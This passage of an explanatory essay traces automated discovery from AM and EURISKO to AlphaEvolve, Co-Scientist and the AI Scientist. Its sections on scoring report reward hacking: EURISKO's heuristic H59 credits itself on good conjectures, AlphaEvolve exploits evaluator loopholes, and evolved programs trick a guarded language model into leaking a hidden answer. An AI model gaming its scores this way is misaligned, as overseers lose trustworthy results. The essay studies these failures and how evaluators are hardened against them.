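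The explanation depends on how AM stored its concepts. Each definition was a short program in LISP, a language in which programs and data are both nested lists. Given any object, the program answered whether the object was an example of the concept. Without some of the notation, the definition of "set of sets" was:

`(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Set))`

In words, s is a set and every member of s is a set. One way AM generalised a concept was to replace a term in its definition. Putting "List" in place of "Set" gives:

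`(AND (List s) (EVERY s List))`

This program accepts any list whose members are all lists. Lists, unlike sets, can repeat elements, so the new concept is more general than the old one, and it makes sense. AM changed a word in the code without reasoning about any of this. It treated the result as the definition of something similar but more general, and stored it as a new concept whose examples it might look for later.

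AM searched through small LISP programs, and its results looked like mathematics because many short LISP programs define useful mathematical ideas. Lenat credits this to the people behind the language, including its designer, John McCarthy, and the logician Alonzo Church. Seen this way, he writes, AM's success looks "much more like a fluke". AM's step to numbers fits this explanation. Its definition of equality had two conditions, and deleting one happened to leave a test for equal length. A different definition might not have had a part that AM could usefully remove.

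The same explanation accounts for the decline. AM built new definitions out of old ones, and as they grew from a couple of lines to half a page, its hit rate, the share of its candidates that turned out to be useful, fell. Part of the reason is that the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. A language with ten symbols has 100,000 possible strings of five symbols, but 100 billion billion strings of twenty. For a blind change to remain as likely to produce a useful concept, the number of useful concepts would have to grow just as fast. The parts of a long definition also depend on one another, so changing one usually breaks something.

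In one project, Lenat gave EURISKO a small language for describing electronic components, with terms for joining pieces of material and applying electric fields. It quickly rediscovered the silicon diode and a common type of transistor, which were short expressions in that language. In another project, EURISKO modified LISP functions, including parts of its own code. It replaced one test of equality with a faster and stricter one, or the reverse. Most of the swaps in one direction were useless, and most in the other caused bugs. The language was still LISP, but these functions were parts of a large, carefully written program, and a random change to such a program is far more likely to cause an error than to produce something new.

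### Cutting heuristics from 60 lines to 3

Heuristics were even harder to modify usefully than AM's long definitions. In Lenat's early attempts, each heuristic had two main slots, IF and THEN, and each slot held a large block of LISP, many of them more than a page long. When the program modified and combined these blocks as AM had done with mathematical definitions, the resulting rules were almost always useless, and some were worse than useless.

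Lenat fixed this by changing the language. He looked through the IF and THEN blocks for code that many heuristics shared, and made a new kind of slot for it. For example, many rules printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing code there. After years of this, dozens of specialised slots had replaced the IF and THEN slots, and the average block of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The old operations for changing and combining code then began to produce valuable heuristics. This was partly because the code was shorter, and partly because each slot's name indicated what its code was for, so the program could make changes that were likely to make sense.

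In one case, EURISKO had often used a rule that Lenat calls H12, so another rule suggested generalising it. EURISKO replaced an AND with an OR in the slot for quickly checking whether H12 might apply. The new version passed this check much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which forbade replacing AND with OR in this kind of slot, became permanent. In a less successful experiment, EURISKO produced a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted, and by luck this rule was among the first it deleted.

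EURISKO could also extend its own language. When it was designing circuits, the slot for a device's parts filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. This triggered a heuristic, and EURISKO split the slot into separate ones for gates, wires and so on. On average it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

Lenat doesn't report a hit rate for heuristics before and after the change, and a lot else in the program changed over those six years. He admits that his general conditions for automated discovery are circular as explanations of AM and EURISKO, because he derived them from those programs. Still, the LISP explanation implied a particular repair, which seems to have worked.

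### EURISKO returns to mathematics

Lenat first applied EURISKO, which is better known for winning a war-game tournament, to elementary mathematics. It started with the same set theory as AM. Lenat, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe had condensed most of AM's heuristics into 50. If AM's only problem had been that it could not invent heuristics, EURISKO, which could, should have got further.

Eurisko repeated many of AM's results and went through about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. It rated around 200 of them interesting, and people later agreed. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. One of the heuristics came from number theory, where multiplying is quick but finding all the ways to factor a number is slow. It was that a program that will use an inverse function even once should usually look for a fast way to compute that function.

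That advice is sensible in many fields and is not specific to numbers. AM had lacked powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and EURISKO did not discover any. Lenat suggests that either great mathematicians had explored the field so thoroughly that simple methods had little left to find, or the program's mathematical knowledge was still in a rigid, traditional form. If the field was exhausted, a better language would not have helped much, whereas the LISP explanation suggests that it would have. EURISKO did not try the same mathematics in a substantially different language, so its run can't show which explanation is right.

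Most of the number-theory concepts in EURISKO came from the program, but Lenat tidied them up by hand. For instance, he replaced a slow method of factoring with a fast one.

### Outputs that could not serve as inputs

Ken Haase, who was reimplementing EURISKO at MIT under the name Cyrano, found a separate fault in AM. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) points out that a program with a fixed stock of concepts can combine them in only so many ways. AM's 115 starting concepts, for example, make 13,225 ordered pairs. To keep going, a program must be able to use its new concepts as material for the next round, a requirement Haase calls closure.

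Many of AM's rules produced results that the same rules could develop further. When AM restricted an operation to a smaller set of objects, for instance, it got another operation, which it could restrict or combine again. CANONIZE, the rule that took AM from sets to numbers, was an exception. It could recognise only a few kinds of similarity between structures, based on simple changes to a list such as reordering or adding elements, and its output, a bag of identical Ts, had no internal structure left for it to work on. Haase says that AM used CANONIZE only once and that the way the rule worked made this inevitable. In his appendix, Lenat seems to credit the same process with a result in the geometry experiment, so AM may have used it more than once, but never to get from numbers to anything further.

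Cyrano's version of the rule was meant to produce a whole class, such as all lists with five elements, instead of one representative bag. Haase expected that Cyrano could then group these classes into larger ones and perhaps reach fractions or the arithmetic of remainders. The program had not got that far when he wrote the paper.

Closure explains only part of what went wrong. AM could apply Compose to itself indefinitely, but the results were worthless. Haase's argument explains why AM's biggest advance wasn't followed by another, but its ordinary mutations became less productive because of the length of the definitions.

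Haase also argues that Lenat supplied part of the discovery himself. AM had made a special kind of bag with some interesting properties, but Lenat introduced the idea that (T T T) stands for everything with three members when he named the bags "Numbers". This matters for judging how much the program had found, though Haase admits that one could call the complaint merely philosophical, since AM went on to do arithmetic whatever the bags were called.

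The same problem may affect Goldbach's conjecture. Lenat's summary gives the usual version, with two primes, but in his task list AM finds only that every even number can be written as a sum of primes, with no limit on how many. This is trivial, because any even number is a sum of 2s. Haase also states the conjecture without limiting the number of primes. If the task list is accurate, AM found only this trivial fact, and the user gave it the conjecture's name.

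### The dispute over the published account

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in an article also called *AM*, argued that Lenat's published account did not match the program, and they called AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". They saw AM as an example of a wider problem in artificial intelligence, in which researchers built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the ideas in them, so other people could not build on them.

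Lenat's own documents partly support the charge. His thesis presents the heuristics as a numbered collection of separate rules, each attached to a concept, but *Evaluating AM* reports that many of them were combined into large blocks of code. This made it hard for Lenat to measure each rule's contribution, as he would have liked to. Lenat also writes that AM received no help from the user in its best run, yet his task list for that run has the user supplying methods for computing square roots, factors and divisors. These methods made AM faster but didn't give it new concepts.

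The journal printed a reply by Lenat and Brown straight after the criticism. Lenat accepted the general complaint about how people in the field reported their work. He and Brown also argued that the choice of representation is crucial to forming theories, and asked where the meaning of the concepts AM discovered "really resides". Their account explains AM better than the thesis did, but it concedes something to the critics, because the thesis had presented AM as proof that a few hundred heuristics could guide mathematical research. The thesis gave little warning that a reader who copied the heuristics but used a less suitable language would probably have got much worse results.

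### What an early success measures

AM's discoveries in its first hour could be credited to its search method or to the fit between LISP and elementary mathematics, and the list of discoveries alone couldn't show which. Lenat could separate the two only by trying the method in a field that LISP suited badly and by watching what happened when the definitions got long. A generator's early hit rate may therefore mostly measure how many of a field's useful ideas are short expressions in the generator's language. Once it has used those up, the rate can fall even though the program is working as before. Language models write their candidates in ordinary language and code, which suit far more fields than AM's definitions did, but a good first batch of research ideas still doesn't show how good the later ones will be.

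## Scoring the results: EURISKO and programs that exploit their score

A program that generates thousands of candidates needs a way to decide which to keep. DENDRAL compared predicted spectra with a real one, and BACON looked for quantities that stayed constant. EURISKO, like AM, gave each of its concepts a Worth from 0 to 1000. It also gave its rules a Worth, and changed these numbers as it gained experience.

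A score like this can go wrong in three ways. The program may be able to alter the score. The score may have loopholes that let some candidates score higher than they should. Or the score may be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the other two.

### EURISKO's Worth numbers

EURISKO stored each concept and each rule as a record that Lenat calls a unit. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, started with a Worth of 500. Its Worth fell to 100 over many simulated battles, because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to the gun and fleets that relied on it lost. A second number, MyWorth, rated how useful the unit had been to the program itself, for instance by how little computing time the unit had wasted. EURISKO spent some time looking for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons, found little, and cut the unit's MyWorth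 from 500 to 400.

EURISKO could tell from these numbers that something had done badly, but not why. Energy guns failed mainly because of armour, but they also cannot hit anything at long range, and EURISKO concluded from their decline that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice, even though range was not the main reason the guns had failed.

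Heuristics also had Worth, and other things being equal, EURISKO gave priority to those with more Worth. General methods such as hill climbing, which keeps making whatever small change improves the result, had low Worth because they had rarely produced anything useful. To reward heuristics for their results, EURISKO recorded in each unit its creator, either a person or the heuristic that first produced it, and recorded the discoverers of each conjecture. Lenat gives no formula, but a heuristic evidently gained Worth when conjectures credited to it did well.

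### The heuristic that added its own name

One of the first heuristics EURISKO produced, H59, soon had a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. He monitored it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture had high worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, an article based partly on interviews with Lenat, wrote that H59 had in effect "learned how to cheat". This didn't require any purpose on H59's part. EURISKO kept producing new heuristics and promoted those whose names appeared on good conjectures, so it would promote any heuristic that happened to write its name there, even if the heuristic did nothing else.

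This was hard to prevent because EURISKO's heuristics had full access to its code. If Lenat had added a check that a heuristic had been running when a conjecture appeared, a heuristic could have disabled the check and received credit just as H59 had. A second check to guard the first would have had the same weakness. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code in a protected "meta-level" that the rest of the system could not modify.

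Lenat probably gave up little by protecting the code, since EURISKO's attempts to improve its own control procedures had always ended in bugs. The protection did not make Worth a better measure of value, though. A heuristic could still reach a high Worth without tampering if it produced conjectures that scored well but that nobody wanted.

### The Traveller fleet

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The game had more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about fifty parameters with roughly ten possible values each, so there were roughly 10^50 possible ships, and a fleet could contain up to a hundred ships. Battles needed little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

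Lenat entered 146 units by hand, covering topics such as weapons, types of damage and how to simulate a battle. He also supplied a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had analysed the game with a mathematical model and believed that the best possible fleet was about twenty giant ships.

EURISKO changed the fleet, threw out versions that broke the game's rules, and simulated battles between the new fleet and earlier ones. After each battle it compared the two fleets and wrote several general rules, each of which would have predicted the winner. It then checked these against past battles. If more than one survived, it built fleets that each followed one of the rules and broke the others, and ran further battles between them. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles, and Lenat puts the computing time at 1,300 hours.

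The final fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured and carried many small weapons. In July 1981 the fleet won the national tournament in San Mateo, California, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. In a typical battle, an opponent with 20 ships sank about 15 of EURISKO's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. After four exchanges the opponent had 1 ship left and EURISKO had 46. Once this pattern became clear, other players resigned early.

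Part of the fleet's strength came from oddities in the rules. When a hit killed some of a ship's crew, the rules cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and put 101 people on them. The first such hit left 100, which was still enough for the ship to fight as before, whereas a crew of 99 would have been cut to 10.

The fleet also included a tiny ship that no ordinary enemy could hit. EURISKO had found the idea by accident, when a lifeboat survived many rounds of a simulated battle. The rules allowed damaged ships to withdraw for repairs, so a losing fleet could leave the tiny ship in front, repair all the others and effectively start the battle again. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent surrendered without fighting.

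### Why the win taught little about fleets

Lenat thought EURISKO had found odd interactions between the rules and "unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers hadn't foreseen, rather than fundamental principles of fleet design. He expected little of this to apply to real navies, but he didn't mind, since his goal had been to win.

The score was nearly ideal for winning the tournament, because the simulator followed the same rules. A fleet that won on Lenat's computer would probably win in San Mateo for the same reasons. But the rules were only a proxy for how real fleets would perform, which EURISKO could not measure. For example, a ship in the game could lose its crew down to the nearest power of ten, which would not happen to a real ship. EURISKO's search favoured designs that exploited such details, where the game was least like a battle.

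Even if Traveller's rules had contained no loopholes, EURISKO could have learned from them only what the game's designers believed about combat. Lenat points out that a discovery program can only reformulate the knowledge that went into its simulator. A program given a simulation of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws, or Lagrange's version of them, but not Einstein's laws.

The organisers tried to close the loopholes. For 1982 they banned repairs, which made the tiny ship almost useless, and changed other rules. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. EURISKO won again, with a fleet made up mostly of fast ships with no armour. Some of its earlier heuristics still applied, including the rule that the best choice in this game is usually nearly, but not quite, the most extreme one. In his own article, Lenat looks forward to the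 1983 contest. He later told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stayed away.

Lenat thought EURISKO had benefited from its lack of common sense. Human players copied what works in real warfare and built the kind of fleet the designers expected, while EURISKO had few preconceptions. He suggested that the program would perhaps have "arrived" when it first failed to win.

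### Lenat's 60 per cent

Lenat supplemented the Worth numbers with his own judgment. After every twelve hours or so of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run, he read through the results. He deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. At that rate, he would have done roughly a hundred reviews over 1,300 hours.

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. EURISKO produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. Lenat recognised the importance of the rest, and he removed mistakes that EURISKO would have corrected only after wasting huge amounts of time.

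In effect, Lenat's opinion was a second score for EURISKO, one that did not depend on the program's own bookkeeping. A person's judgement had also exposed H59, which the Worth numbers had ranked near the top. We can't tell from the tournament results how well EURISKO would have done without Lenat's help, and the 60/40 split is only his estimate. Few other people saw the program at work. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, a programmer who goes by White_Flame writes that Lenat's papers avoided the technical details and that Lenat later said he had no copy of the program. White_Flame found the code in a Stanford archive in 2023, after Lenat's death, and another enthusiast has since run EURISKO almost unchanged. Rerunning the Traveller experiment with nobody weeding the results would be a good test of Lenat's estimate.

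### Evaluators that the program cannot edit

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, work similarly to EURISKO's fleet design. They keep a population of programs, pick some of the best, have a language model write variations on them, run the new programs and score the results. The language model's changes are far better informed than EURISKO's early random mutations. FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines using millions of samples from the model, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

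The score comes from an evaluator, a separate piece of code that the user normally writes. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives a simple geometrical example in which AlphaEvolve tries to maximise a radius. The language model rewrites only the function that proposes the centres of the circles. The surrounding test code rejects malformed answers and calculates the radius itself, so the function can't substitute a larger one. This is the same protection as Lenat's protected meta-level, but it is part of the design from the start rather than a later repair.

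Such systems have made real discoveries. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits FunSearch with record-breaking cap sets, which are sets of points with no three in a line, and with better methods for packing items into bins. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in eleven dimensions, where the previous record was 592.

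The paper also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve raised its score by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. AI researchers call this reward hacking. The programs could not change the evaluator, but they could find inputs that it scored incorrectly.

### Loopholes and how to close them

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted had such a loophole. AlphaEvolve had to find a function that maximized a certain ratio, which the evaluator calculated from areas under curves. Computers usually estimate such an area from the height of the curve at a limited number of points. This works well for smooth curves, but AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that the evaluator measured wrongly. The scores were impossibly high, since mathematicians had already proved that the ratio cannot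 exceed 0.411.

Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions, which are flat between fixed points, so that the evaluator can calculate the areas exactly. With that restriction, AlphaEvolve improved records on several related problems. Some of the new record-setting functions were also very irregular, and one had 50,000 steps. Someone who removed bad results by eye, as Lenat did, might have thrown these out along with the false ones.

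Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain if it has a given share of all possible links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted each one as a point, with link density on the horizontal axis and triangle density on the vertical axis. It then joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area scored better. But the true minimum is a curve with several upward bulges, and a straight line between two points on a bulge passes below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and it got a better score than the true curve would have.

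The networks were valid, but the original evaluator wrongly counted every point on a straight line between two of them as possible. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with bounds they could prove. Removing links never adds triangles, and adding links raises the density of triangles at most three times as fast as the density of links. From each point, the new evaluator therefore drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of these lines. That area can never be smaller than the area under the true curve, so AlphaEvolve could improve its score only by finding better networks. It then converged on the correct curve.

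In both cases, a known limit exposed the error. On an open problem with no such limit, a false result that slightly beat the old record could easily be mistaken for a discovery.

A surprising score can also be right. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew the exact boundary of a region and used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm it. AlphaEvolve couldn't rule out as much as they expected. When they examined the polynomials it found, they realised they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. Another mathematician, Tang, later proved the two inequalities this experiment suggested.

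A language model inside the test can create a loophole. In one game, AlphaEvolve wrote programs to identify hidden functions. A correct guess earned 1,000 units. A program could spend 1 unit to find the function's value at a point, or 10 to ask a simple question of a cheap language model that had the answer. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but it sometimes began a reply with words like "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic or not is straightforward". Soon the highest-scoring programs were those that tricked it into revealing the function fastest. Georgiev and colleagues then restricted the model to yes or no and treated any other reply as yes. This stopped the model from revealing the function, but it often gave wrong answers, and the resulting programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

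They built other safeguards into their evaluators in advance:

| Problem | Possible loophole | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange seven long cylinders so that each touches all the others | Nearly parallel cylinders, which can exploit rounding errors | Every contact must lie inside a fixed cube |
| Find a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distance from it | Moving corners very close together or very far apart | A fixed overall size, and a penalty for short sides |
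| Find the largest sofa that fits through a corridor with two turns | Small errors that build up over thousands of movements | Tiny movements, and a rigorous check of which parts stay inside |

For the sofa, the rigorous check guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, while the best estimate was 1.84.

Stricter evaluators can be slower or exclude valid solutions. For a problem related to sphere packing, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. In a problem about points and lines, rounding can make an arrangement that narrowly fails appear to succeed, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates. This also excluded some valid arrangements.

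A strict score can also guide the search poorly. For the cylinders, the evaluator could have counted contacts, but the search was faster and more successful with a score based on the distances between cylinders, because it gave partial credit for near misses. One solution is to search with a lenient score and apply a strict test afterwards. For the touching spheres, the search accepted arrangements with a total overlap of less than about one part in 100 billion billion, and a mathematical argument then showed that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

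### Accurate scores for the wrong thing

A tighter evaluator doesn't help when the score is already correct for every candidate but doesn't measure what people want. For example, mathematicians count the different results from adding any two numbers in a set of N numbers, and the different results from multiplying any two. They want to know how small the larger count can be as N grows without limit. Georgiev and colleagues studied a version that uses remainders after division by a prime number p, with N close to the square root of p. In the best known constructions, the larger count is roughly N to the power 1.5.

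With primes of about a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The counts were correct, but after working out how the sets were built, Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from N being small. They believe that the saving depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of N, which grows very slowly. It is about 2.3 at the size tested, N = 31,600, and only 5.4 at N = 10^100. No computer could have tested sets large enough for the advantage to disappear, so the researchers needed theory to show that the score was misleading.

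Fixing this fault means changing what the score measures, and the program can't decide that for itself. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend. They can do this only if they know something about the goal that the current score leaves out. Traveller's organisers kept changing their rules, but they would have needed evidence about real ships to turn the game into a test of naval design.

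Sometimes the change is easy. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 by 2025 grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for square grids of every size, but they scored it only on sizes that were perfect squares. It found the best answer for all of those, including 2025, which is 45 squared. Its results on other sizes were inconsistent because those results had no effect on which programs AlphaEvolve kept.

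## Telling a new finding from a rediscovery

A good score doesn't show that a finding is new. Lenat, for example, learned that Ramanujan had anticipated one of AM's best ideas. Someone has to search the published literature, and a search that finds nothing may have missed the right paper. Many builders of early discovery systems avoided this difficulty by testing their programs on famous results.

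### Why builders test on known results

People can check a program's answer when the result is already known. Langley recommends testing future discovery systems in simulated worlds that obey known laws, so that researchers can count how many parts of a law a program got right and how many experiments it needed. Nobody can say how much of the truth a program has found when it works on real data from a new field. Past discoveries can also serve as tests. KEKADA, a program by Kulkarni and Simon, designed experiments to explain surprising results. It worked out the urea cycle, the reactions by which the body gets rid of surplus nitrogen, by a route close to that of the biochemist Hans Krebs. Interpretability researchers likewise test agents on circuits (parts of a neural network) that people have already explained.

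If a program can't find Kepler's law in a clean table of distances and periods, there is little reason to trust it with an unknown law. Passing such a test shows only that the program can get from one starting point to one result. This may be weak evidence of how it would do on open problems, for three reasons.

The people who set up a rediscovery test know the answer, so they may build part of it into the input, as BACON's developers did when they prepared its data tables.

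The answer may also be in a language model's training data. Given the distances and periods of the planets, a current model may derive Kepler's law from them or reproduce it from its training data, and the output looks the same. Kramer and colleagues point out that the standard test problems for equation discovery are in the training data of the language models that people now use for this task. Nobody has studied closely enough how much this affects the results.

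Finally, builders may report only their successes, so a system that recovers one famous law and misses nineteen others can look impressive.

### Swanson's links between separate literatures

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for discoveries whose parts were already in print, but in separate papers that nobody had read together. In 1986 he proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up. Some papers reported that these patients tend to have thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that narrow too readily. Papers on diet reported that fish oil counteracts all three. Swanson found almost nothing that connected the two groups of papers. In 1988 he used the same method to link magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven intermediate connections.

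Doctors soon tested fish oil on patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a double-blind trial that gave 32 patients either fish oil or an olive-oil placebo. Fish oil improved tolerance to cold in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease. The doctors cited fish oil's effect on blood vessels as their reason for the trial, so they may have had the idea without Swanson.

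Swanson's hypotheses were good, but it is less clear how much his method contributed to them. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that he had Raynaud's and frequent migraines, which gave him personal reasons to choose these topics. Science contains a huge number of possible pairs of topics, and most links between them lead nowhere, so looking for connections between a disease and a suspected treatment is much easier than starting with the disease alone and searching for any treatment. The essay, which draws on a critique by Kostoff and colleagues, describes Swanson's procedure as a way of collecting evidence for a hunch. This criticism weakens the claim that a procedure found the fish-oil hypothesis, but it doesn't make the hypothesis less new.

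Swanson's examples then became a standard test for programs that search the literature for hidden links. *Demonstration of a Literature Based Discovery System based on Ontologies, Semantic Filters* (Reed and Cutsuridis, 2020) still used the fish-oil link to validate a new system. This is a weak test because developers who know the answer can adjust a program's filters until fish oil comes near the top of the list, and one correct link doesn't show how many false ones the program also produces. Papers published after 1986 discuss fish oil and Raynaud's together, so a fair test must use only older papers. Even that may not be enough if the program includes word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. Embeddings trained on recent text may already place fish oil close to Raynaud's.

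### Keeping the answer out of the test

One remedy is to give a system only what people knew before a certain date and see whether it reaches a later discovery. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

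Such a model could not have read the answer, as long as no later text got into its training data. The choice of year matters, though, because Einstein had already published the idea that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable in 1907. The testers would also know that gravity was the right thing to ask about. If the model picked out gravity by itself, from everything that puzzled physicists in 1911, that would be much stronger evidence than if it were told to work on gravity.

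It is cheaper to test an existing model on problems that people solved after its training data ended, or whose solutions nobody has published. In February 2026, mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, using ten unpublished research problems. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the company's agent, Aletheia, solved six of them in the week allowed, the best result. Once the solutions to such problems are public, they can end up in later models' training data, so the testers need new problems.

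Neither method helps with a finding that has no known answer to compare it with. Experts have to search the literature for earlier versions of such a finding, and their instructions seem to matter. In earlier studies, experts rated how novel AI-generated research ideas seemed. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper, with methods that matched step by step, or borrowed heavily from one. The researchers who wrote the source papers checked these cases. The documents didn't credit their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors missed the copying.

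Having experts search for earlier sources is probably the most reliable way to check whether research is new, but it takes a lot of their time. If they find no source for a document, that doesn't prove the idea is original, because they may have missed one.

### The co-scientist and bacterial gene transfer

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents built on the Gemini language model. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them or compare them in a tournament, and others rewrite the best ones. Its best-known test used a question whose answer was known but unpublished.

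The question was how the same kind of cf-PICI, a piece of bacterial DNA, could turn up in many different species of bacteria. Cf-PICIs make their own shells and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance from one bacterium to another. A typical phage, a virus that infects bacteria, has a shell containing its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. A team led by José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa at Imperial College London had found that cf-PICI shells can join up with tails from different phages, which lets cf-PICIs enter different bacteria.

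When Google approached the Imperial team, they realised that checking an answer to an open question might take years. Levey explains in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they therefore asked a question whose answer they already knew from their own experiments. Within two days the system returned five ranked hypotheses, and the top-ranked one was the team's own. Penadés wondered whether the system had got into his computer, and Google told him it had not.

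Co-Scientist could not have copied the finished result from a paper, but people have disputed how much of the result was already in print. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) says the system had "only minimal background information". But it could also search the web, and Levey lists research papers, databases and "private documents submitted manually" among its sources.

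*A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, a 2023 paper from Penadés's group, had already made public the idea that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had received this paper. The system still had to propose that cf-PICIs can use tails from phages of other species. According to New Scientist, the team had earlier assumed that the tails came only from phages infecting the same cell.

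The system took a step that had not been published, perhaps because it did not make this assumption. But the step was much smaller than the popular comparison of ten years' work with two days suggests. The team's years of work also included the experiments that confirmed the hypothesis, which the system did not do. We can't tell from one success how often the system would do as well on other questions.

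The co-scientist also reviews the novelty of its own ideas. When it proposed a drug called KIRA6 for a form of leukaemia, it noted that other researchers had already explored the drug's target in that disease, but not with KIRA6, and it rated the novelty as moderate. An assessment like this is more useful than a yes or no. But Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on open-access papers, so it may miss earlier work behind a paywall.

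### The AI Scientist's novelty check

In 2024 the company Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, which it said could automate the whole research process, from ideas to finished papers. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems (programs that suggest things such as films) and gave it working code and two example ideas. The AI Scientist generated ten more ideas.

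To check whether an idea is new, the system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers. It reads the abstracts and other details of up to ten results and can repeat this up to ten times. If it finds no clear match, it labels the idea novel.

The system labelled all twelve ideas novel, including micro-batching, an established way of splitting up training data, and the two examples that Beel and colleagues had supplied knowing they were not new. One of these examples was e-fold cross-validation, a recent method for testing models with less computation. Papers containing that exact term were on Semantic Scholar, but the system didn't cite them even in its own paper on the method. Beel and colleagues attribute the mislabelling to a reliance on keyword matching. That can't be the whole explanation here, because a search for the method's name should have found the papers.

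The rest of the work was also poor. Coding errors stopped five of the twelve experiments. In the e-fold experiment, the system was supposed to try four settings but used the same one throughout. The seven finished papers cited a median of five sources. The evaluation was small, covered a single topic and used a language model from May 2024, so it is weak evidence of what current agents can do.

A larger audit from October 2026, *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found a different problem. It tested seven existing novelty checks and one of its own, called ClaimNov. The first part used 95 papers that appeared after March 2026, too late to be in the judge model's training data. A language model rewrote each paper as four proposals that looked new, with changes ranging from a different voice to a complete restructuring with a different starting point. Each check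 then compared each of the 380 proposals with a pool of up to 20 papers twice, once with the original paper in the pool and once without it. A good check would reject the proposal only when the original was in the pool.

For the second part, Liu and colleagues had a model generate 3,000 ideas from 30 earlier papers. They selected 400 ideas that had at least one contribution researchers published after March 2026, and no contribution that the labelling model could find in earlier work. A good check would accept these ideas.

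| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected, original in the pool | Disguised papers rejected, original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 51.8% |
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

The filter by Si and colleagues caught every copy because it rejected nearly everything. Another check, ScholarEval, rejected none of the good ideas and none of the copies.

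The AI Scientist's novelty check accepted every old idea as new in Beel and colleagues' evaluation, but rejected about half of the good new ideas in Liu and colleagues' evaluation. These results are compatible because the evaluations differed. In the first, the system had to find the relevant papers in an enormous database. In the second, it was given a short list of similar papers and a newer language model as judge. The check seems to have had trouble finding earlier work and, when given similar papers, to have mistaken new ideas for old ones too often.

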